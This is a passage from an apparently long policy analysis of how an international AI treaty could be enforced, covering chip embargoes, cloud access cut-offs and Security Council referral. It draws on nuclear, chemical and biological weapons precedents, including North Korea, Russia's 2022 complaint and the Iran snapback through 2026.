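| No chipmaking equipment | Years for new factories; sooner for machines that need foreign parts and repairs | Its existing factories |
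| No rented chips abroad | Hours | Its own data centres and any models it has downloaded |
| Surrender of hardware | When the chips leave the building | Trained models and expertise |

Denying a violator new chips does little to stop a violation already under way, because the violator can finish its training run on the chips it has. Hardware locks would restrict those chips, but most chips now in use don't have such locks.

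Cutting off access to rented chips is the fastest of the four penalties, since a cloud company can close an account in minutes. The treaty body could order it on suspicion and lift it if the suspicion proved wrong, with less lasting damage than most penalties. It works best against a state that rents most of its computing power, so treaty drafters have a reason to encourage renting over buying. But the violator could look for another supplier, and a cloud company may not know who a customer registered in a third country is acting for.

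A violator has to cooperate for its hardware to be surrendered, as it does when the IAEA calls for the return of equipment. Suppliers would be in a stronger position if they leased chips rather than selling them, because a violator would then be holding someone else's property. They could also demand a deposit large enough to make returning the chips cheaper than keeping them. Neither arrangement would persuade a government that valued the chips more than the money, but either might persuade the company that runs the data centre.

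### Why the leverage is weakest where it matters most

A joint chip ban would be a serious threat to most countries. Countries other than the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and nearly all of them depend on imported chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could therefore cut off almost all legal supply to, say, a Gulf state with ambitious data centre plans. Smugglers would get some chips through, as they have to China, but probably too few to keep a large AI industry growing.

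The United States also depends on TSMC and ASML, but a chip ban against it is hard to imagine. Both companies rely on American software, machinery and parts, so Washington could retaliate by shutting down much of their production. Even a complete ban would leave the United States with the world's largest stock of AI chips. Restricting market access might work better, because American AI companies want to sell in Europe and Asia, and governments there could bar any company that took part in a forbidden training run.

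The threat of a chip ban is weaker against China because China already can't buy the best chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added controls on equipment in 2023. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

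China also makes its own AI chips, so a foreign embargo could keep it behind in a race to build the largest models but could not keep it under a limit as low as 10^24 operations. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That output is small compared with American purchases, but large relative to the limits in the draft treaties. A tenth of it, 20,000 chips, would reach 10^24 operations in less than two days if each chip performs about 8 × 10^14 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity.

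The parties could create new leverage by making chip sales a benefit of the treaty. When China joined, it would gain access to foreign chips for use in monitored data centres, and it would lose that access after a violation. American officials who designed the export controls would presumably object that China would keep any chips delivered before a violation. Renting China computing power in a third country would meet that objection, but Chinese companies would then depend on data centres that another government could switch off, and Beijing has spent years trying to reduce that kind of dependence.

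## Referral to the Security Council, step by step

A treaty body has little leverage over a state that can do without voting rights, technical aid and imported chips. The Security Council can do more, because its orders bind every UN member. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all provide for referring cases to the Council, but they differ on who may refer a case and how serious the breach must be.

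### Who can refer a case

The nuclear clause leaves the least choice about whether to report a violation. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors "shall report the non-compliance" to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all the agency's members. The General Conference, which approves the agency's other reports to the UN, does not have to approve this one.

Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement makes this less clear, because under it the Board "may" report. In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) concluded from the negotiating history that the negotiators chose "may" so that the Board could act on strong suspicion. In his view, it doesn't entitle the Board to delay reporting a finding. The Board has nevertheless delayed reports on Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report the case until February 2006, and it did not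 refer its June 2025 finding until 9 September 2026 (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

The Statute also has a second route, Article III.B.4, which requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, even if there has been no breach. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board implicitly linked the two clauses in its 2005 finding on Iran. An AI treaty would benefit from a similar provision. If criminals stole the weights of a dangerous model, the Council ought to hear about it even if every government had complied with the treaty.

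The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a higher threshold for referral. Under Article XII, the conference of all the parties must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the General Assembly and the Security Council, though the Convention doesn't define gravity. If such a case is also urgent, under Article VIII the Executive Council refers it directly, which requires 28 of its 41 votes. The Executive Council used a milder option in the same paragraph of Article VIII in 2020, when it gave Syria 90 days to account for its chemical weapons, according to HSToday.

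The Biological Weapons Convention has no treaty body to make a referral, so Article VI lets any party that "finds" a breach complain to the Council by itself. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, points out that, oddly, the accuser has to be certain while the Council merely "may" investigate. An early draft came with a resolution for the Council to adopt, which would have committed it to respond to complaints and ruled out a veto, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

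None of these clauses obliges the Council to act, because it is not a party to the treaties.

### The path through the Council

A referral starts with a letter from the head of the agency, who sends the treaty body's resolution to the UN in New York, usually with the inspectors' reports. In September 2026 the IAEA Board asked its Director General to send the new resolution on Iran together with the earlier ones, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The UN normally circulates such letters to all its members, so an AI treaty body would have to remove trade secrets first.

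The letter doesn't guarantee a meeting. A Council member usually has to request one from the president, and the presidency passes to a different member every month. If a member objects to the agenda, the Council holds a procedural vote, which no member can veto. In December 2014 the Council voted 11 to 2 to put human rights in North Korea on its agenda, over the objections of China and Russia. Nine members could likewise vote to hold a public debate on training runs by the United States or China, even if that country objected.

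Next, one member drafts a text. On most subjects this "penholder" is France, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the permanent members often bargain over the draft before the ten elected members see it. The Council may settle for a statement by its president, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members and imposes no sanctions. In a resolution, "calls upon" is normally a request, whereas "decides" usually creates an obligation. In Resolution 2231 on Iran, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Council "decides, acting under Article 41", that all states shall comply with certain restrictions.

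Drafters normally add the Article 39 finding when a resolution imposes binding sanctions. The finding is often a single sentence in the preamble, and it can be the hardest one to agree on.

The Council then usually sets up a sanctions committee to oversee the measures. The committee has the same fifteen members and decides by consensus, so even an elected member can stop it from adding a company to the sanctions list. A panel of experts may help by tracing smuggled goods and front companies. The Council generally has to renew a panel's mandate every year or so, and a permanent member can end the panel by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel in 2024.

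Each state carries out UN sanctions at the national level and reports back to the UN (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). For a chip embargo, officials would have to refuse export licences, check cargo and make cloud companies screen their customers. A government that does this badly is breaking its obligations under the UN Charter, but the usual consequence is criticism in an expert panel's report.

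### The nuclear record

The IAEA has reported six states to the Council, by Carlson's count.

| State | Reported | What the state had done | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Ran a secret enrichment programme | Condemned the breach in Resolution 707; sanctions from the Gulf War were already in force |
| Romania | June 1992 | Separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under its communist government | Nothing |
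| North Korea | April 1993 | Refused a special inspection | Urged it to comply in Resolution 825, without sanctions |
| North Korea | February 2003 | Expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Met but agreed on nothing; imposed sanctions in 2006, after missile and nuclear tests |
| Libya | March 2004 | Ran a secret weapons programme, which it had since renounced | Welcomed its decision in a president's statement |
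| Iran | February 2006 and September 2026 | Hid nuclear work from inspectors | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | Failed to declare a suspected reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | Discussed the case without a decision |

Romania and Libya were easy cases because both governments wanted to disclose past violations. Iran is the only one of the other four that the Council sanctioned because of a referral, without a war or weapons test first. All six states were fairly weak when the Board reported them, so the table contains no evidence about how referral would work against a leading power.

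### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in one operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two sites near the Yongbyon reactor that looked like disguised stores of nuclear waste, where further samples might have settled the question. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites, and on 25 February 1993 its Board gave North Korea a month to agree.

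On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea cited American military exercises with South Korea and accused the IAEA of bias. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions.

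The Council took almost six weeks to respond. On 11 May it adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and respect its obligations, but made no Article 39 finding and imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, but it did so after direct talks with the United States.

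When North Korea unloaded its reactor fuel in 1994 and left the IAEA, the United States circulated a plan for sanctions, but set it aside after Jimmy Carter visited North Korea. That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The agreement was a better result than the Council had achieved, although the threat of sanctions may have helped produce it.

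The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and its partners agreed to suspend the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many governments rejected this reasoning, but the parties to the treaty have never formally settled North Korea's status.

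On 12 February 2003 the Board referred the case again, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council met on 9 April but couldn't agree even on a statement, because China opposed any pressure. China preferred to host talks, which began that August. Meanwhile North Korea extracted plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods it had stored under the freeze, and in February 2005 it declared that it had nuclear weapons.

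The Council acted against North Korea only after conspicuous missile and nuclear tests. North Korea fired seven missiles on 5 July 2006, and ten days later the Council unanimously required states to stop missile-related trade with it. China and Russia had insisted on leaving out any reference to Chapter VII. On 9 October North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later, in Resolution 1718, the Council found a clear threat to the peace and acted under Article 41. It banned trade in heavy weapons, luxuries, and nuclear and missile goods, ordered states to freeze assets, and created a sanctions committee. It added a panel of experts in 2009, after a second nuclear test.

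Thirteen and a half years after the first referral, sanctions could make North Korea's nuclear programme more expensive but could not prevent the bomb, and the country has kept its weapons. An AI treaty would have a worse version of this problem, because a forbidden training run produces no explosion that foreign seismographs can detect. The Council might have only a technical report to act on until somebody used the model.

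### Russia's complaint of 2022

No state used Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention for almost half a century. Cuba accused the United States in 1997 of spreading a crop pest, but did not pursue the accusation further after an inconclusive meeting of the parties. Russia raised its accusation against the United States and Ukraine in the Security Council three times between March and May 2022. The parties met in Geneva that September, and on 24 October Russia lodged a formal complaint under Article VI.

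Russia also attached a draft resolution, which a party without a Council seat could not have put to a vote. Under the draft, all fifteen Council members would have formed a commission of inquiry, which would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had until 30 November, less than a month, to organise itself, investigate and report. It would have been the first such investigation the Council had ordered, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

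The UN's disarmament office told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the resources to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The ten abstentions alone were enough to defeat the draft, and Zanders reports that the elected members had arranged them beforehand to avoid a public split.

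Speeches in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* record indicate roughly what elected members expect from an accuser. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to need an answer. Norway found mostly Russia's own assertions in the documents, and objected that the accuser had drafted the Council's response. Mexico thought the 28-day timeframe unrealistic, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an investigation and how it should work. China called the request legitimate, saying that some of Russia's questions had gone unanswered.

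This vote left unresolved whether the veto applies to creating a commission, a legal question that matters for AI. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed to get enough votes and did not mention a veto. Zanders infers from this that the Council treated creating a commission as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. The inference looks weak, since a draft with two votes in favour fails whether or not a veto applies, and at least one permanent member's lawyers considered the matter substantive. Older practice is also mixed. The great powers declared in 1945 that the veto would cover investigations, yet in 1959 the Council sent a subcommittee to Laos although the Soviet Union voted against it.

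If the decision to open an inquiry is procedural, nine Council members could open one into an American or Chinese data centre despite that country's objections. The investigators would still need the country's permission to enter, so they might have to rely on satellite images, records of chip sales and witnesses abroad.

The complaint also damaged the Convention itself. At the review conference that followed, Russia blocked any mention of the Geneva meeting or the Council vote, and the parties ended without a formal review of how the Convention was working. Miotti's draft AI treaty could be misused in the same way, because parties would report their suspicions straight to the Council.

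### Could a training run threaten the peace?

Legally, the Security Council could probably treat non-compliance with an AI agreement as a threat to the peace. It has never limited such threats to armed attacks. In 1992 it treated Libya's failure to respond fully to requests over the Lockerbie airliner bombing as a threat, and in 2014 it did the same with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

The weapons precedents are closer to the AI case. In Resolution 1540, the Council called weapons proliferation a threat without naming a state or waiting for an attack. In April 2022 Council members described the "development, production and use" of chemical weapons as a clear threat, according to Global Issues' *Consign chemical weapons to 'pages of history', urges disarmament chief* (2022). Supporters of an AI treaty could argue that building a dangerous model resembles developing a weapon, and that the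 Council need not wait for anyone to use the model.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because governments had already outlawed chemical and biological weapons by treaty and few claimed a legitimate use for them, whereas training runs are ordinary business. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI offers as a free download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, five times the limit in their draft agreement. The Council would find it awkward to call a smaller training run a threat to the peace when anyone can already download that model.

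A case would be stronger if it rested on something other than the operation count, such as what the model can do. Resolution 1540 requires states to control "related materials", which include technology that is on national control lists and could help someone design a biological weapon. A government could put the weights of certain models on its list, as the United States did in January 2025 under a rule it abandoned four months later. This approach would cover models that help to make weapons, but not a system that was dangerous because nobody could control it.

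The Council can also treat a state's defiance as the threat, much as it did with Libya in 1992, if the state has shut out inspectors and ignored an order to stop. It then wouldn't have to decide how dangerous the model was, which its members are poorly placed to judge. But defiance may not be enough, since the Council did not find a threat in 1993 when North Korea refused inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

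The political prospects for referral are weaker than the legal basis for it. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a statement on AI that recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and promised to follow AI's implications for peace. The statement took no position on AI governance, and the Stimson Center attributes its careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. France was the only permanent member to sign. At a Council debate in September 2025, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI.

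Parties to an AI treaty could make Security Council action more likely by declaring in the treaty's preamble that developing superintelligence without authorisation threatens international peace. The declaration wouldn't bind the Council, but a Council member that had signed the treaty would have trouble arguing the opposite.

### Clauses an AI treaty would need

The IAEA and the OPCW each have a **relationship agreement** with the UN that covers reports and the exchange of information. A referral doesn't strictly require one. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the UN Secretary-General can bring any threat to the Council's attention under Article 99 of the Charter. But an AI treaty body would want to settle the details before a crisis, especially who may brief the Council and how the UN will protect companies' secrets.

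**A trigger.** In the nuclear system, referral depends on the Board's finding. This would work poorly for the draft treaty with a two-member council, because either member could block a finding. The treaty could instead require the head of the technical staff to notify the Security Council, without a vote, once a state has kept inspectors out of a declared site for 48 hours. Both governments might find this easier to accept than an accusation, because the notice would report only that inspectors were kept out, without judging guilt. The treaty should make an exception for real emergencies such as a fire. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement has one for unusual circumstances that limit access, provided the state promptly arranges another way for inspectors to do their work. Carlson notes that no state had ever invoked it.

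The IAEA Statute sets no deadline, which is how a finding could wait fifteen months. A treaty can impose a timetable on its own staff and parties, though not on the Council. Parties with a Council seat could promise to request a meeting within two days of a notice and to vote for putting the case on the agenda. They could also ask the Council for the kind of advance commitment that the biological weapons negotiators gave up on. Resolution 255 of 1968 is a partial precedent, since in it the Council recognised that it would have to act immediately if anyone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons.

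Even a very fast Security Council would be too slow to stop some violations. Suppose a state shuts out inspectors and starts a training run on ten thousand chips the same day. The notice goes out on day 2 and the Council meets on day 4. If it then needs five days, as it did after North Korea's first nuclear test, it adopts sanctions on day 9. Resolution 1718, which imposed the North Korea sanctions, gave governments another 30 days to report on the steps they had taken to implement them. Here that would be day 39. The run passes 10^24 operations on day 3 and 10^25 on day 29. Sanctions could punish the state for this run or deter another, but they would be unlikely to interrupt it.

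**A standard of evidence.** In practice, "all possible evidence" meant whatever evidence the accuser had. An AI treaty could require a referral to include the chip count, the power and job records, the inspectors' level of confidence, and the state's reply. If the state has withheld the records, the referral could cite that refusal instead, since Carlson considers blocking inspectors a serious enough breach to justify a finding of non-compliance by itself.

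**Continuing powers.** Zanders notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no procedure for returning a case to the parties after the Council has dealt with it or failed to. An AI treaty should keep its inspections and any order to stop training in force throughout, so that a deadlock in the Council doesn't suspend them.

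## Iran, 2003 to 2026: referral and snapback tested

The IAEA's referral of Iran in 2006 led to UN sanctions, which the Security Council later lifted under a negotiated deal. The sanctions returned in 2025 under a rule called the snapback, although Russia and China wanted them to stay lifted. The snapback is the closest thing in existing practice to a way around the veto.

### From a secret plant to the Council

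In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran. One, near Natanz, was to house centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a breach, because the reporting rules Iran then followed required it to give the IAEA the plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors found clearer breaches when they asked how Iran had developed its centrifuges. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had used a little of it to test centrifuges in a Tehran workshop. An AI treaty could avoid the gap in Iran's reporting rules by requiring states to declare a large data centre when construction begins.

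The Board took three years to make a finding, mainly because France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were negotiating with Iran. In October 2003 Iran promised them that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. That November the Board deplored Iran's past breaches but did not use the word "non-compliance". In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment, and on 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Venezuela cast the only vote against, while Russia and China abstained.

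Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the case to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Russia and China voted in favour after agreeing with the other permanent members a few days earlier that the Council would not act before March. Iran retaliated by ending the wider inspections, so the IAEA lost the ability to monitor part of the programme before the Council had acted.

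### Sanctions from 2006 to 2010

The Council began with a statement by its president in March 2006. Over the next four years it adopted six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions.

| Resolution | Date | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium within a month |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Banned sensitive nuclear and missile supplies, froze assets and created a sanctions committee |
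| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Added travel bans and asked states to inspect suspicious cargo |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran, restricted its missile work and created a panel of experts |

Russia and China voted for all six resolutions but weakened the texts in negotiations. The sanctions exempted the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr, and none of them stopped Iran from selling oil. Brazil and Turkey voted against the last resolution because they had just negotiated a nuclear fuel swap with Iran and wanted to give it a chance.

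Iran ignored every demand to stop enriching. It had a few hundred centrifuges running when the sanctions began and about 19,000 installed by late 2013, roughly half of them in operation.

### Did sanctions bring Iran to the 2015 deal?

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran would cut its centrifuges by two-thirds and give up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to the American ambassador's summary in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). In return, the Council would end its sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps.

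The negotiators disagreed about what had produced the deal. At the Council meeting that endorsed it, the American ambassador said the sanctions had played an important role, and the French ambassador credited a mixture of dialogue and sanctions. Iran's ambassador called the sanctions unjustified and said nobody had ever proved that the programme was not peaceful.

The economic evidence favours the American and French account. Iran's oil exports fell by about half between 2011 and 2013, and its currency lost more than half its value. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted, and an interim agreement followed that November. But most of the economic damage came from American penalties on banks and a European oil embargo, which went well beyond what the Council had ordered. The Council helped less directly, through the preamble to Resolution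 1929, which noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work. Western governments used that sentence to justify their own measures.

Trita Parsi, a critic of the sanctions, argues in *Losing an Enemy* that the breakthrough came when the United States accepted, in secret talks in Oman, that Iran could keep some enrichment. In March 2005, Iran had offered the Europeans a phased plan that would have started with 3,000 centrifuges, while the 2015 deal let it run 5,060. By centrifuge count, the West got worse terms after a decade of sanctions. However, the 2005 plan would have expanded to industrial scale later, and the 2015 deal had tighter limits on uranium and stronger inspections.

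Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions policy for the US government during the talks, argues in *The Art of Sanctions* that economic pain has to come with terms the target can accept. Later events support him. After 2018, renewed American sanctions cut Iran's oil exports further than in 2013, but the terms on offer were much harsher, and Iran expanded its nuclear programme. A chip embargo on a state that broke an AI treaty would probably also need to come with terms the state could accept, such as renewed access to chips in monitored data centres.

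### How the snapback works

The United States did not want to lift the sanctions if Russia or China could later veto their return. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this by reversing the question that the Council would vote on:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
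2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution doesn't pass, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A Russian veto of the resolution in step 3 would only bring the sanctions back. To keep them lifted, Russia and China would need nine votes in favour and no vote against from the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Any of those three could notify the Council and then veto the continuation of relief, so its notification practically decided the outcome.

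Iran got some protection in return. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed, provided the contracts complied with the deal. The arrangement would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless a state had used the snapback by then. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

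### Why Russia and China accepted it

Two months before the deal, Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, publicly ruled out any automatic return of sanctions. After voting for Resolution 2231, he told the Council that the deal contained "reliable filters" for disagreements, according to the UN's record. He presumably meant the deal's dispute procedure, in which the participants would discuss a complaint for several weeks before anyone took it to the Council.

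Russia and China also had much to gain. Both wanted the sanctions lifted, and Resolution 2231 allowed arms sales to Iran, with the Council's approval for the first five years and without it after that. The snapback could restore only sanctions that both had already voted for, and they could expect it to go unused if the deal held. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in October 2025 that the American and Iranian foreign ministers had worked out the clause between them, and that Russia saw no reason to object once Iran had accepted it.

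Most importantly, Russia and China gave up their veto only over sanctions against a third country, Iran. For a snapback to work fully in an AI treaty, the United States and China would each have to give up the veto over sanctions against itself.

### The United States leaves, then claims the snapback

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran waited a year before exceeding them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the permitted 3.67 per cent and close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

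In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant in the nuclear deal even though it had since withdrawn. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including the United Kingdom and France, and successive Council presidents declined to start the procedure. In September the United States nevertheless announced that UN sanctions had returned. Almost no other government acted on the announcement, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

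The resolution did not specify whether a state could leave the deal and keep its right to restore sanctions. No one had the authority to rule on the question, so the answer depended on how many governments accepted the American reading.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the European notification

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*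 (2026).

The snapback was due to expire in four months. In a letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) warned that they would use it unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted their offer of an extension. To get the extension, Iran had to resume cooperation with inspectors, address concerns about its uranium and return to serious negotiations. The E3 notified the Council on 28 August, 51 days before the snapback was due to expire.

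The same day, Russia and China proposed a resolution that would have extended the deal's term by six months, to 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report (2025). On 8 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the resolution that the snapback procedure required. The next day Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections.

The Council voted on South Korea's text on 19 September, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reported. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The text was five votes short, so it would have failed even if the three permanent members that opposed it had no veto. The E3 had more political support than the mechanism required, since one permanent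 member's negative vote would have been enough to block the text.

Russia and China put their six-month extension to a vote on 26 September and lost by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records why some members thought the Cairo agreement was insufficient. France wanted to know the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium and called this a "minimal demand". Sierra Leone welcomed the agreement but objected that the resolution gave no timetable of steps for restoring access. Russia replied that Iran had already made serious progress on the European conditions.

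The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT). Iran had made the Cairo agreement conditional on sanctions not returning, and it declared the agreement over in November after the IAEA Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran.

### Two versions of the law

Russia told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The United Nations reported that, in Russia's view, Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October and the sanctions would stay lifted.

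In one letter, Iran accused the E3 of "chronic non-compliance" with the deal and denied that they had any legal standing to trigger the snapback. The International Court of Justice gave some support to this kind of argument in a 1971 opinion on Namibia, when it advised that a party that disowns its obligations can't keep the rights that go with them. The E3 had done little to offset the American sanctions, and had kept some missile-related sanctions that the deal required them to lift in October 2023. They maintained that keeping the missile sanctions was a lawful response to Iran's breaches. China blamed the American withdrawal for the whole crisis and said it had left Iran "no choice" but to reduce its compliance.

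According to the United Nations, the British ambassador answered that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. That is the better reading, because the text doesn't require the notifying state to have a clean record or to prove its case. Russia and China also took part in the vote on 19 September, which South Korea said the Council was holding under the resolution's terms. A vote to keep the sanctions lifted would have been unnecessary if there had been no valid notification.

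Unlike in 2020, UN officials acted on the notification. The sanctions committee's lists of people and companies went back online, as the E3 pointed out in a letter rejecting the claim that the snapback was void. The restored measures freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals, target missile development and order Iran to suspend enrichment.

However, the Council never reached a common view. Before the votes, Security Council Report noted that analysts had predicted Russia and China might challenge the revived sanctions committee and a new panel of experts. Both governments say the arms ban doesn't exist, yet it depends heavily on them because they are potential suppliers of weapons to Iran.

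### The new referral of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The remaining member did not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to diplomats who spoke to the Associated Press (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

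By then the United States and Iran had been at war for more than six months. Inspectors had not entered the sites bombed in June 2025 and could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stockpile was enough for about ten if enriched further.

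Accounts differ on which breach led to the referral. ABC News attributes it to the June 2025 finding over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association links it to a finding that it dates to June 2026, over Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites and to update its reports on nuclear material. The difference affects Iran's defence, which rests on the American and Israeli strikes. Its ambassador to the IAEA said they had made safe access "materially impossible", and its foreign ministry told state television that any non-compliance stemmed from the attacks. The strikes may excuse Iran's refusal to open some of the sites, but they can't explain the traces, which the Board had condemned before the strikes began.

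The referral was unlikely to produce new sanctions. China and Russia, either of which could veto a new resolution, joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. It was also an odd case to send to the Council, since most members thought Iran was already under full sanctions, while Russia said the Council had finished with the subject in October 2025. The American ambassador to the IAEA defended the vote as a message that safeguards obligations "are not optional".

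Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iranian and American officials had exchanged views indirectly in New York three days earlier, but the Arms Control Association described the diplomacy as stalled.

### A sanctions committee without a panel

The snapback revived two bodies meant to oversee the sanctions, the committee created by Resolution 1737 and its panel of experts. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so Russia and China could not end it by refusing to renew it. But it decides by consensus, so they could block its work. In March 2026 they declared that the Council could not re-establish either body.

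Their objections affected the Council's other work. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August the members had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who would lead the Council's committees in 2026. On 10 September, the day after the new referral, Russia and China again rejected the Iran committee's legitimacy. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that this effectively blocked the committee's work.

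The panel of experts was in an even weaker position, because its mandate needed renewal every year. The UN Secretary-General had proposed members, but the Council's members never approved them, so the panel had no members during the year it was legally authorized to work.

On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, nine days before the mandate was due to expire. Russia had first objected to holding the meeting, arguing that the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer before the Council, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

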